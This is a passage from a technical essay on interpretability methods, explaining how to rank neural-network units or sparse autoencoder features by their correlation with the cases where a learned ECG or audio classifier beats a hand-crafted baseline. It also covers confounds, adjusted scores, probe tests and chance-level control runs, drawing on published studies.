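Suppose the invented example has 500 samples in each class, with 130 of the learned-only cases in the first class and 10 in the second. A unit that outputs 1 on every sample of the first class and 0 on every sample of the second has a rho of 0.35 with the learned-only target, well above the earlier unit's 0.24. Yet it contains no information about which samples within a class the baseline will miss. Its output is constant within each class, so its AUC there is 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero. If its output also varied at random within each class, its overall rho would be 0.30 and its rho within each class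 would still be zero.

The Swedish ECG data are lopsided in the same way. About 31% of the patients with an occlusion are learned-only cases, compared with 1.9% of those without one. A unit that only detected occlusions, and did so perfectly, would have a rho of 0.25 but an AUC of only 0.61 for learned-only cases. A unit with no tied values and an AUC of 0.70 would have a rho of 0.11. A large disagreement between rho and the AUC can therefore be a warning.

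Such units are also poor candidates because high selectivity is clearly not enough to infer that a unit is important. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews experiments on whether networks depend on units that respond selectively to one class. In one experiment, networks with more selective units generalised no better, and sometimes worse. In another, researchers penalised class selectivity during training, and the networks performed about as well or better. The evidence is mixed, since removing many selective units at once suggested that they were mildly beneficial, and in language models the units selective for linguistic features mattered more than others.

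Scoring each class separately tests whether the class label explains the high score. If the score stays high within the class that has 130 learned-only cases, the label can't be the explanation.

### Difficulty, confidence and loudness

Some samples are harder than others for any classifier, perhaps because the recording is noisy or the case is unusual. A rule with fixed thresholds may misclassify moderately hard samples that a network can still classify correctly. A unit that responds to noise would then be active on many learned-only cases and on samples that both models get wrong, much like the unit in the top row of the table above.

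Neuroscientists face a similar problem when hard and easy tasks produce different brain activity. In *Effect of task difficulty on blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal*, people judged the direction of moving dots while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Average activity in the visual areas showed no effect of difficulty, but the detailed patterns of activity did in all seven areas. As a precaution, researchers often use reaction time to measure difficulty. *Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* added differences in reaction time to its statistical model and found that they explained none of the differences in brain activity and that including them did not change the main results.

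For a screen, the measure of difficulty should come from outside the two models. It could be how often doctors disagree about an ECG, or how often several unrelated classifiers get it wrong. Defining hard samples as those the baseline gets wrong would be circular, because adjusting for difficulty would then remove part of the target. With an outside measure, one can sort the samples into bands of similar difficulty and compute the score within each band.

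A unit may also track the network's confidence. When a language model is uncertain about the next word, its probabilities tend to move closer to each word's general frequency in text, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that push them in that direction. The activation of these neurons is related to the model's uncertainty and need not correspond to any particular property of the input. In an ECG network, a comparable unit might be active on borderline traces, which probably include many of the cases where the two models disagree.

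A unit may also score highly because it reflects the network's answer rather than helping to produce it. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, recorded from two brain areas in monkeys that were judging their own movement. Neurons in both areas seemed to respond to the movement in similar ways, but their activity mainly reflected the sensory input in one area and the monkey's choice in the other. Most classifiers have no feedback from the output to earlier layers, but a unit near the output may still reflect an answer that earlier layers have already determined. A useful check is to correlate the unit's activity with the network's confidence on samples that both models get right. If the correlation is strong, an ignored feature may not be needed to explain the unit's behaviour on samples that only the network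 gets right.

Length and loudness are easier to deal with because one can measure them exactly. Suppose a unit has a rank correlation of 0.76 with loudness, the value Slizovskaia and colleagues found for one of their neurons. If the network beats the baseline mainly on loud recordings, so that loudness has a correlation of 0.30 with the learned-only target, the unit gets a score of about 0.76 × 0.30 = 0.23 from loudness alone. To check for this, one can bring all recordings to the same loudness, or cut them to the same length, and repeat the whole screen, with both models classifying the adjusted recordings. The network may never have trained on recordings like these, so it is worth checking that its accuracy hasn't dropped.

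### Wrong labels, data sources and artefacts

A learned-only case may be a mislabeled sample that the baseline got right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, then had five people review each flagged sample, or a random selection of flagged samples in the largest sets. The algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, and for 2,916 of these, at most two of the five reviewers agreed with the label.

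These errors were mostly systematic, so a network can learn them. Northcutt and colleagues compared larger and smaller image classifiers on the mislabelled images. The larger ones did better against the original labels but worse against the corrected ones. A rule that experts wrote from medical knowledge cannot pick up the habits of whoever labelled the dataset, so such errors tend to favour the network.

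With two classes, correcting a wrong label turns a learned-only case into a baseline-only case. Suppose 20 of the 140 learned-only cases in the invented example have wrong labels. After correction there are 120 learned-only and 60 baseline-only cases, and the accuracy gap falls from 10 to 6 percentage points. Before correction, a unit that responds to whatever misled the labellers would rank high. The remedy is for people who haven't seen either model's answers to relabel all the samples on which the models disagree, including the baseline-only cases, because corrections to learned-only cases alone can only shrink the gap.

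Differences between hospitals, scanners or recording sessions can also produce a high score. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, analysed 23,602 hip X-rays. They averaged each of 2,048 channels over its positions, as a screen does, and found that the scanner was the biggest source of variation between X-rays. A classifier trained on these averages identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 but fractures with only 0.78. When they matched test patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and falls, the AUC for fractures fell to 0.67. When they also matched hospital variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is no better than guessing. A random test set of about the same size gave 0.77, so the smaller sample didn't cause the drop.

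If one hospital supplies most of the learned-only cases, any unit that recognises that hospital's scanner will rank high. But matching cases on confounding variables doesn't always lower a model's performance. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test with another group's fracture model, for which they had fewer variables to match, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The equivalent for a screen is to compute each unit's score separately for each hospital or scanner and check whether it stays high.

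Samples recorded one after another can also produce misleading associations. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random, independently of the task. Because the action values also changed slowly, 42% of these neurons were wrongly identified as encoding a value. When they mixed the trials in random order, 8.5% were, slightly below the chance level. In the concert recordings, where each sample is one second of singing, a unit that drifts with the singer's volume or the microphone could easily line up with a long stretch of learned-only seconds. It helps to check whether the association holds within most of the recordings.

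The most direct shortcut is an artefact that reveals the label. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found one in a standard set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the lower left corner, and one of the two classifiers they studied relied on it. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced that classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse, and adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction from car to horse. The other classifier, a deep network, relied on the horse and rider, and its output barely changed when the tag was removed.

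The deep network also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected its decisions one at a time. Pictures had to be square, so a program padded their borders, and in airplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network used this pattern to recognise airplanes, and its output changed strongly when Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding method.

A tag or a padded border technically meets the definition of an ignored feature, and a unit that responds to it would correctly explain the accuracy gap, but that explanation wouldn't show how to recognise a horse. Researchers can check for such an artefact by removing it where it occurs, inserting it where it doesn't, and counting how many learned-only cases disappear. If nobody knows what the artefact might be, data from another source are the best protection.

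### The same features, used better

A network can also beat the baseline without any new information. The ST rule turns each measurement into a yes or no, so an ST segment just below the threshold in five leads has no effect on the result. A network could add up the five heights. All its units would then measure ST height in some form, and those that combine the leads well would probably rank high.

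For a single unit, Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, makes the idea exact. Let f(x) be the neuron's output on an input x, and g(x) a known formula, such as the ST height in one lead. The neuron contains the same information as the formula, no more and no less, if

f(x) = φ(g(x))

for some invertible function φ. One can then recover the formula's value from the neuron's output and the other way round. Wetzel proves that, for smooth functions on a connected range of inputs, this is the case exactly when the gradients of f and g point along the same line at every input. (The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the input raises the output fastest.) The definition also gives a quick test for a screen. A continuous invertible function of one number either always rises or always falls, so the Spearman correlation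 between the neuron and the formula must be 1 or −1. A unit that comes close to this with one of the baseline's features is a poor candidate for an ignored feature.

A unit may combine several of the baseline's features, so a low correlation with each one doesn't show that the unit detects a feature the baseline ignores. By the chain rule, the gradient of such a combination is a weighted sum of the features' gradients. But checking every unit for this is laborious, and features such as the height at a detected point of the trace often have no clean gradient.

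A more practical check looks at the whole model instead of its units. One trains a flexible model, such as a small neural network or a large collection of decision trees, on the baseline's features alone. It should use the same training samples as the learned model and receive the raw measurements, so ST height in millimetres in every lead instead of the rule's yes or no. Then one computes how much of the gap it closes:

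share closed = (flexible accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (learned accuracy − baseline accuracy).

In the invented example, a flexible model with 86% accuracy closes (86 − 80) / (90 − 80), or 60%, of the gap. If the model was trained adequately, ignored features can explain at most the remaining 40%. Running the screen again with the flexible model as the baseline should lower the rank of units that scored high only because of the rule's clumsy use of thresholds.

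If the flexible model closes the whole gap, the baseline's features are sufficient for the network's accuracy, but the network may have used different ones. Wetzel warns that a model which reproduces a network's output need not rely on the same features. If the gap stays open, the flexible model may have had too little data, poor settings, or bad measurements, like those from the pitch-tracking software in the concert study. The flexible model can also exploit confounds. The ST rule uses age and sex only to set its threshold, but a flexible model could use them to guess who is likely to have an occlusion.

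### Adjusted scores

Adjusting the score for a suspected confound is quicker than repeating the screen with altered data or a new baseline, because it can use the activations already on disk.

Scoring within strata means grouping samples that share a value of the confound, such as class or hospital, computing the AUC in each group, and averaging the results. This removes the influence of anything constant within a group, whatever form that influence takes, but it makes the estimate less precise when groups contain few learned-only cases. With 130 learned-only cases among 500 samples, the AUC of an unrelated unit varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. With only 10, the standard deviation is 0.09, and an AUC of 0.6 could easily arise by chance. Dividing the 130 cases by two classes, three hospitals and four levels of difficulty would produce 24 groups with an average of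 five or six learned-only cases each. Weighting each group by its number of learned-only cases is therefore better than counting all groups equally.

Partial rank correlation handles a confound that varies continuously. With u for the unit, t for the target and z for the confound, and all correlations computed on ranks,

partial rho = (rho(u,t) − rho(u,z) × rho(t,z)) / √((1 − rho(u,z)²)(1 − rho(t,z)²)).

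Suppose the unit with a correlation of 0.76 with loudness has a score of 0.24. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.24 − 0.23, and the partial rho is 0.02, so loudness accounts for nearly all of the score. A correlation that remains after such an adjustment is more convincing. *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition* reports Spearman correlations of brain activity with reward and with difficulty that remained significant after partialling out reaction time.

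The adjustment removes less of a confound's effect when the confound is measured poorly. If the loudness readings had a correlation of only 0.7 with the true loudness, their correlations with the unit and the target would both shrink to about 0.7 of their size, and the partial rho would be 0.15 instead of 0.02. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found something similar when they added the animal's choice to the analysis, as many studies do to exclude neurons that only encode the choice. The share of misidentified neurons fell only from 38% to 36%, presumably because a single choice gives little information about the probability behind it. The formula also removes only relationships that rise or fall steadily. If the baseline fails on both very short and very long recordings, length may explain the score even if its rank correlation with the target is near zero. Analyzing short, medium and long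 recordings separately would reveal this.

The third adjustment addresses the coupling described at the start of this section. One keeps only the baseline's errors and asks whether the unit is more active on the learned-only cases than on those that both models get wrong. B is zero for all of these samples, so a unit that merely tracks the baseline's failures gains nothing. But the comparison opens the door to units that track the learned model's successes of every kind, including confidence units. A second comparison, between learned-only cases and those both models get right, holds L fixed and closes it again. For the three units in the first table, the differences in mean rank are:

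| What the unit tracks | Learned-only minus both wrong | Learned-only minus both right |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline's errors | 0 | 200 |
| Learned-only cases | 200 | 200 |
| The learned model's successes | 200 | 0 |

Only the unit in the middle row passes both comparisons. The group that both models get wrong is often small and contains many mislabelled samples, so the first comparison will be noisier than the second.

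Selecting samples by the models' errors can create associations that don't exist in the full data. For example, 1,000 ECGs from patients with an occlusion might include 200 in which the ST segment is too low for the rule and 200 that are noisy, with 40 in both groups, as expected if the two problems were unrelated. The rule misses every ECG with either problem, while the network fails only on the noisy ones. The learned-only cases are the 160 ECGs with low ST segments and no noise, and both models fail on the 200 noisy ones. A unit that responds only to low ST segments is active on all 160 learned-only cases but on 40 of the 200 others, which gives it an AUC of 0.90 among the rule's errors. In the full data, though, the network gets 80% of the ECGs right whether the ST segment is low or not.

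The association appears because any ECG that the rule gets wrong for reasons other than noise must have a low ST segment. The unit also passes the second comparison, since none of the ECGs that both models get right has a low ST segment. But the unit only measures the feature that the rule uses, and it doesn't explain how the network recognises these occlusions. Checking the unit's correlation with ST height would reveal this, as would comparing outcomes among patients with the same ST height.

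Adjusting for too much is just as risky. Suppose a unit responds to abnormal T waves, which make the network both more confident and more often right where the rule fails. The unit's score might be 0.24, its correlation with confidence 0.60, and the correlation between confidence and the target 0.40. The numerator of the partial rho is then 0.24 − 0.60 × 0.40 = 0, so adjusting for confidence discards a unit that detects exactly what we were looking for. The arithmetic is the same as for loudness, but loudness is a property of the recording before the network runs, while confidence is a consequence of the feature. Correlations alone can't distinguish these cases. As a rule, one should adjust for things that were fixed before the network ran, such as class, hospital and length. An adjustment for confidence is worth reporting, but it isn't a reason to drop a unit.

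### Units that the screen misses

The score can also be near zero for a unit that matters. Suppose one unit is active when the main spike of the heartbeat points up and another when the T wave points up, and the network's advantage comes from detecting when the two point in opposite directions. In the invented example, suppose each unit is active on 500 samples, and each of the four combinations of active and inactive units occurs in 250 samples. Of the 140 learned-only cases, 70 activate only the first unit and 70 only the second. Each unit is then active on half of the learned-only cases (70 of 140) and half of the others (430 of 860), so both have an AUC of 0.5 and a rho of zero. A variable that is 1 when exactly one unit is active and 0 otherwise has a rho of 0.40.

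If a later layer computes this combination in a single unit, screening that layer will find it, so it is worth scoring every layer. Otherwise, one would have to score pairs of units. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, which a computer can feasibly score, but testing so many makes a high score by chance far more likely.

The screen also misses any unit whose activation never varies, because its covariance with any target is zero, even though the network may depend on it. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a close example. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, up to four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in an internal state for a short sentence are enormous, the largest more than 10,000 times the median. They appear in the same places with nearly the same values whatever the text. Setting these four to zero lowered the model's average accuracy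 on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their usual mean left it at 68.94%, so the model depends on the numbers but not on their variation.

Not every model depends this heavily on its large activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Setting the large activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.91 to only 5.28 for Falcon-2-11B, but from 4.99 to about 26 million for Mistral-7B. Setting them to the mean made almost no difference in most cases. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the internal state containing these activations points in nearly the same direction for very different inputs.

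In real models the values fluctuate slightly. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, so a screen would compute a rho from variation that the model doesn't need. Ablation would show that the model depends on the unit, but it probably depends on it just as much in the cases that a simple baseline also gets right.

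## Studies that rank units by correlation

Researchers have ranked units by their correlation with several targets other than a record of which model was right, and the target determines what a high rank means.

### Translation neurons and written hypotheses

An early method needed no labels. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, assumed that if separately trained networks all develop a similar neuron, the neuron is probably important. (The scene-classifier study in the first section is by a different Bau.) They trained 18 models, three for each of five target languages and three that only copied English, and compared the 500 neurons in the top encoder layer of each. One of their scores, MaxCorr, is a neuron's strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any neuron in any other model. MinCorr, a stricter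 score, takes the neuron's strongest correlation in each of the other models and keeps the weakest of these. They used two further methods to find information that the other models spread over several neurons.

Erasing the top neurons reduced translation quality, but many of them tracked a word's position in the sentence. In one English–Spanish model, position explained at least 63% of the variance in eight of MinCorr's top ten neurons and three of MaxCorr's. Bau and colleagues suggest that position is simple enough for a network to represent with a few neurons, while information about the current word is spread over many. Saletta and Ferretti's later score for networks trained on Java code works much like MaxCorr.

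Agreement between networks is still a useful second test for the screen. One neuron in an English–Arabic model distinguished present from past tense. Its best matches in the other two English–Arabic models correlated with it at 0.66 and 0.57, but in the three models that only copied English, no match was stronger than 0.33. A top unit is less likely to be an accident if it has an equally high-ranking match in a network trained from a different random start. The unit may still track a confound. For example, every network trained on the same hospital's X-rays can learn to recognise the scanner.

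DeepBase, also from 2018, tests researchers' existing hypotheses by scoring many units against many user-written functions at once. Sellam and colleagues found that published code for such analyses was hundreds or thousands of lines long, and that each script worked for only one model and dataset. DeepBase was up to 72 times faster than a standard Python version.

DeepBase can find only what somebody has thought to write down. Newer tools let language models propose the descriptions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a published set in which each neuron's description was the one of 20 machine-written candidates that best predicted its activations. This removes the need to guess in advance, but a description that predicts activations well doesn't show whether the neuron helps the network beat a hand-crafted baseline.

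### Loss and success as targets

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, looked for neurons behind particular skills in Qwen 1.5, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. A neuron in such a model has one activation per token (a word or part of a word), so one normally has to average the activations or pick one. They instead trained 20 extra input vectors, called a soft prompt, to improve the model's answers, leaving the model itself unchanged. They placed these vectors after the text and recorded each neuron only at those 20 positions, where the model has already processed the whole text. They then computed the neuron's ordinary correlation with an outside measure at each position and kept the highest of the 20 values. Taking the highest of 20 also makes high values more likely by chance, so any control run has to do the same.

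One experiment used sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share the same words. The outside measure was a label for whether a pair involved this shortcut. Most neurons had low correlations with the label, and the cut-off for the top ten was 0.43.

Another experiment used only the model's loss on multiple-choice arithmetic problems, without any labels. Zhao and colleagues took the neuron whose activation correlated most strongly with the loss and read the ten problems on which it was least active. All ten were multiplications that one could solve from the last digit alone. For example, 56,510 times 52,373 must end in 0, so if only one option ends in 0, it is the answer. The neuron's activations clearly differed between problems where this shortcut worked and problems where it didn't.

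This is perhaps the best published example of what a screen is for, since ranking by performance led to a property that nobody had labelled. But the experiment uses only the learned model's loss. In the identity cov(r, L − B) = cov(r, L) − cov(r, B), it estimates something like cov(r, L) but not cov(r, B). A simple program that multiplies the numbers would also solve these problems, so none of them would be a learned-only case against that baseline. Zhao and colleagues describe their results as correlational, and note that the method depends on how well the soft prompt has trained and on having a clear outside measure.

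Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ranked the neurons of agents that learn by trial and error to operate a simulated robot arm or play Atari games. Their target is success. At each step they note whether a neuron's activation is above its own average and whether the agent's performance is above its average. The score is

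score = max(agreement, 1 − agreement),

where agreement is the share of steps on which both are above average or neither is. They then protect the top neurons while the agent learns a new task, by multiplying each update to a neuron's weights by 0.2 × (1 − score). A neuron with a score of 0.8 therefore changes at 4% of the normal rate.

Agreement is simple, but it depends heavily on how often the unit and the target are each above average. In the invented example, 14% of the samples are learned-only cases. A unit that exceeds its average on a random 10% of samples agrees with the target on 0.10 × 0.14 + 0.90 × 0.86, or 79%, of them. A unit that exceeds its average on 75% of the learned-only cases and 46% of the others is clearly related to the target, but it agrees on only 0.14 × 0.75 + 0.86 × 0.54, or 57%, of samples, so it would rank far below the unrelated unit. An agent that nearly always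 succeeds or nearly always fails would cause the same problem. Rank correlation and the AUC avoid it, because an unrelated unit has a rank correlation of about 0 and an AUC of about 0.5 however rarely it is active.

Steps are also not independent samples. In the Atari games, Lan and colleagues base performance on the total score over a whole episode, so all the steps in an episode share one outcome. The number of episodes is therefore a more accurate sample size than the number of steps.

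### Ranking sparse features

Two studies from 2026 rank sparse features instead of units. A sparse feature is a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a fixed weighted pattern over all its units. A sparse autoencoder finds such patterns by learning to rebuild the layer's activations from a few of them at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. If x is the list of activations in a layer, feature *i* has the activation

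f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

and the autoencoder rebuilds x as

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i,

where d_i is the feature's direction. Training adjusts w, b and d to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features so that most of them stay at zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both 2026 studies use a variant that keeps only the *k* most active features and sets the rest to zero.

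Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, studied Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion parameters that predicts how fluids and similar systems evolve. They trained an autoencoder with 22,528 features on one of its middle layers, which has 2,816 activations at each position. Their test case was a shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and form whirls. At each time step of one simulation, they summed each feature's activation over a grid of 1,024 positions. They then computed the Spearman correlation between these sums and enstrophy, a standard measure of how strongly a fluid swirls.

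The top feature's correlation with enstrophy was 0.85. To see what chance could produce, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and took the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, which was 0.30. About 10% of the features, or roughly 2,250, exceeded this threshold (a figure caption in the same paper gives 6%). They conclude that correlation with a single physical quantity is not enough to isolate the features that matter.

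The threshold is probably too low. Enstrophy changes gradually over a simulation, and many features may also change gradually for unrelated reasons, like the drifting simulated neurons of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein. Shuffling the time steps destroys this gradual change, so the shuffled data underestimate how often two slow trends correlate by chance. The features were not very stable either. Several responded to the same parts of the flow in two simulations at time step 15, but the resemblance disappeared later. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't rule out that the autoencoder, the choice of a single layer or the ranking created some of the patterns.

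Their ranking is in a sense the reverse of a screen, which is meant to find parts of the network that the baseline's quantities do not account for. Enstrophy is a hand-crafted feature, so the parts that correlate highly with it resemble what physicists already compute. The physics setting would suit a screen too, since a numerical simulation supplies the right answer at every step. For example, Walrus produces too much small-scale structure, and features could be ranked by their correlation with that error. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compared the errors with the features, but they report that the relationship remains unclear.

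*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) comes closer to the screen's target. Its tool, SAEfarer, uses an autoencoder with 6,144 features to examine a classifier that assigns news articles to World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. For each feature, the tool collects the articles with at least one token that activates it and counts them by true and predicted class. The user can then rank features by the overall error rate or by any share of these counts, such as the percentage of articles that are Sci/Tech but that the model classifies as Business.

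Adapting this to a screen would take little work. One would instead count each feature's activating samples by the four outcomes and rank features by the share that are learned-only cases, the same measure that made the mostly-zero unit a good lead earlier. A percentage favours rare features, so the minimum number of active samples matters even more here. SAEfarer shows how often each feature activates and lets the user filter the list.

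Kerrigan and colleagues point out that their ranking ignores how strongly a feature activates. One feature activated most strongly on phrases about nuclear weapons and less strongly on international conflict more broadly. Another responded most to the Space Shuttle and weakly to the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. The ranking counts every article with any activation, so it treats strong and weak matches alike. It also doesn't establish cause. Five doctoral students tried the tool, and some found features with high error rates on articles where the model's confusion looked reasonable, but they couldn't tell from the short excerpts whether the label was wrong. Anyone reading learned-only cases would face the same difficulty, so it is worth displaying the whole sample.

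### Testing a ranking with a classifier

A common way to test a ranking is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on only the top-ranked units and measure how well it predicts the target. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that this test does not separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe.

They studied the 768 neurons in each of three layers of multilingual BERT, a language model, using grammatical properties such as number and tense in nine languages. This gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer. For each combination, they ranked the neurons in three ways: by the weights of a linear probe, by how much each neuron added to a probe that assumes Gaussian (bell-shaped) activations, and by the difference between the neuron's mean activations for different values of the property.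 They then ran both probes with each ranking, its reverse and a random order.

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than the random order and every reversed ranking did worse, as hoped. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was more accurate with randomly chosen neurons, or even with those ranked worst, than the linear probe was with its own best neurons. In other combinations the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian one. Memorisation partly explains this. When Antverg and Belinkov assigned random labels to words, the Gaussian probe tended to learn these too, so its accuracy was weaker evidence about the neurons. The linear probe also did better with a small set of neurons from the Gaussian ranking than with a small set from its own.

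A test of a screen's ranking should therefore keep the probe fixed and change only the units. In the invented example, the same probe could be trained on the top 20 units, the bottom 20 and several random sets of 20, to compare how well each version separates held-out learned-only cases from other cases. Because learned-only cases are rare, the AUC of the probe's output is a better measure than accuracy.

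The network may still use units that do poorly in this test. The ranking by difference in means did not excel with the probes, yet its top neurons affected the model's output more when Antverg and Belinkov changed them. The screen's score is closely related to that ranking, because for a yes/no target it depends on the difference between two mean ranks. The score may share this advantage, but grammatical properties are a different target from relative accuracy, and nobody seems to have checked whether the advantage carries over.

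### Are single units the right candidates?

All of this assumes that the property we are looking for has its own unit, or at least its own sparse feature. Templeton and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They took a random subset of features from an autoencoder with about a million features and correlated each one with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They found almost no resemblance between the text that activated a feature and the text that activated its best-matching neuron. Neurons in a random sample also tended to respond in several unrelated contexts, and were clearly harder to interpret than randomly sampled features.

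However, a feature can have a low correlation with every neuron without depending on thousands of them. If it is the sum of *m* uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is 1/√*m*, or 0.29 for twelve neurons.

A correlation screen would miss a signal even if it were spread across only twelve neurons. Suppose their sum has a correlation of 0.24 with the learned-only target, and each neuron is related to the target only through the sum. Each neuron has a correlation of about 0.29 with the sum, so its correlation with the target is about 0.29 × 0.24, or 0.07. With 1,000 samples and 512 unrelated units, about 15 of those units would score at least that far from zero by chance. The twelve neurons would be mixed in with them, and the ranking would not show that the twelve belong together.

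Arora and colleagues studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They found that keeping about 200 neurons preserved this behaviour when all others were fixed at their average, and that sparse features required about as many units. Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse features by a wide margin, which Arora and colleagues attribute to where the earlier work recorded and how it estimated each neuron's influence. It recorded the outputs of the MLP, the part of a layer that contains the neurons, after the MLP had mixed the neurons' activations into a shorter list. Circuits built from these outputs must be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the activations themselves. Even with the activations, the older method of estimating influence required somewhat more neurons than features, but a newer method, RelP, removed this difference.

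The two findings are compatible because Templeton and colleagues asked whether one neuron follows a given feature across all kinds of text, while Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons are enough for one narrow behaviour. Two hundred neurons could carry the grammar of a few sentence patterns without any of them matching a feature. Arora and colleagues also selected neurons by their estimated influence on the answer, not by correlation, so a screen by correlation might not find the same ones. They concede that such circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The practical lesson for screening a language model is to record the activations inside the MLP, before the mixing step.

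Whether units line up with functions may depend on the activation function. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks on eleven tasks from cognitive science. They took two unrelated tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a signal and judging which of two signals is stronger, and looked for separate parts of the network that served each one. A part could be a set of units, or a set of directions after rotating the activation space or applying a more general linear transformation to it. The index in the table is high if removing either part harms its own task but not the other.

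| Parts consist of | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smoothed version of ReLU, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Single units separate the tasks in the softplus network but not in the tanh network, where the tasks are separated along other directions. Arora and colleagues suspect that neurons are good candidates because the activation function acts on each of them individually. But tanh also acts on each neuron individually, so this property can't be sufficient.

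Saha and colleagues report similar results for larger networks, separating content from style in images and grammar from meaning in sentences. Their evidence is weaker because they checked which samples lay close together along the chosen directions instead of removing those directions. Still, a screen that finds no high-scoring unit may have missed a direction. One can search for it by training a linear classifier on all units at once to predict learned-only cases, since the classifier's weights define a direction. With 512 weights and 140 learned-only cases, the classifier can easily fit chance patterns, so it should be judged only by its score on held-out samples.

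### Running the screen on sparse features

Sparse features are a middle option because the autoencoder finds directions without needing labels for the learned-only cases, so it can train on any unlabelled recordings. The screen then proceeds as before, using feature activations instead of unit activations, but several details change.

Most features are zero on most samples, so the AUC undervalues them even more than it undervalued the mostly-zero unit. If a feature activates on ten of the 1,000 samples in the invented example, and seven of those ten are learned-only cases, its AUC is only 0.52 and its Spearman correlation is 0.16. It is better to sort features by Spearman correlation and show next to it the share of activating samples that are learned-only (here 70%).

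The larger number of candidates also means that stronger evidence is needed for any one of them. If 512 unrelated units each activated on ten samples, the chance that at least one would activate on seven or more learned-only cases is about 4%. With 22,528 features, as in the Walrus study, we would expect one or two to do so by chance.

Pooling over positions can reintroduce sample length as a confound. In SAEfarer's autoencoder, eight of 6,144 features are active on each token. If features were equally common and tokens independent, a given feature would activate at least once in 6% of 50-token articles and 12% of 100-token ones. When learned-only cases are longer than average, almost every feature scores slightly higher. Comparing samples of similar length removes most of this effect.

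Some features never activate. In the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, the share of dead features was 2%, 35% and 65%. The rule for constant units covers these. Information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is a more serious problem. The three autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was missing, and the ignored feature could be in that part. To check, one can pass the reconstructed activations through the rest of the network and count how many of the 140 learned-only cases remain. If 50 are lost, no ranking of the features can fully explain those 50. One can also add the size of the reconstruction error to the ranking as an extra candidate.

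Finally, an autoencoder may split one property over several features. An ECG network's response to abnormal T waves might become one feature for each part of the heart, each covering only a few of the learned-only cases. Grouping candidates by correlation works for near copies of a unit, but it would miss these features because they activate on different patients. Their directions may still be similar. Templeton and colleagues found that features with similar directions consistently had related meanings, so it makes sense to compare the directions d_i of the top features and score each close group by its summed activation.

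## Control runs that test the ranking

Some unit will rank first even if no unit in the network is related to the learned model's advantage. Before studying the samples behind that unit, it makes sense to find out how high the top score would be by chance.

### The best of many unrelated units

Suppose the network in the invented example has 4,096 units, none of them related to the outcomes of the 1,000 samples. If the samples are independent, each unit's Spearman correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√999, or 0.032. A unit picked in advance would have a correlation beyond ±0.062 5% of the time. Among 4,096 units, about 205 would be that far from zero, and the best would typically reach 0.12, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.60.

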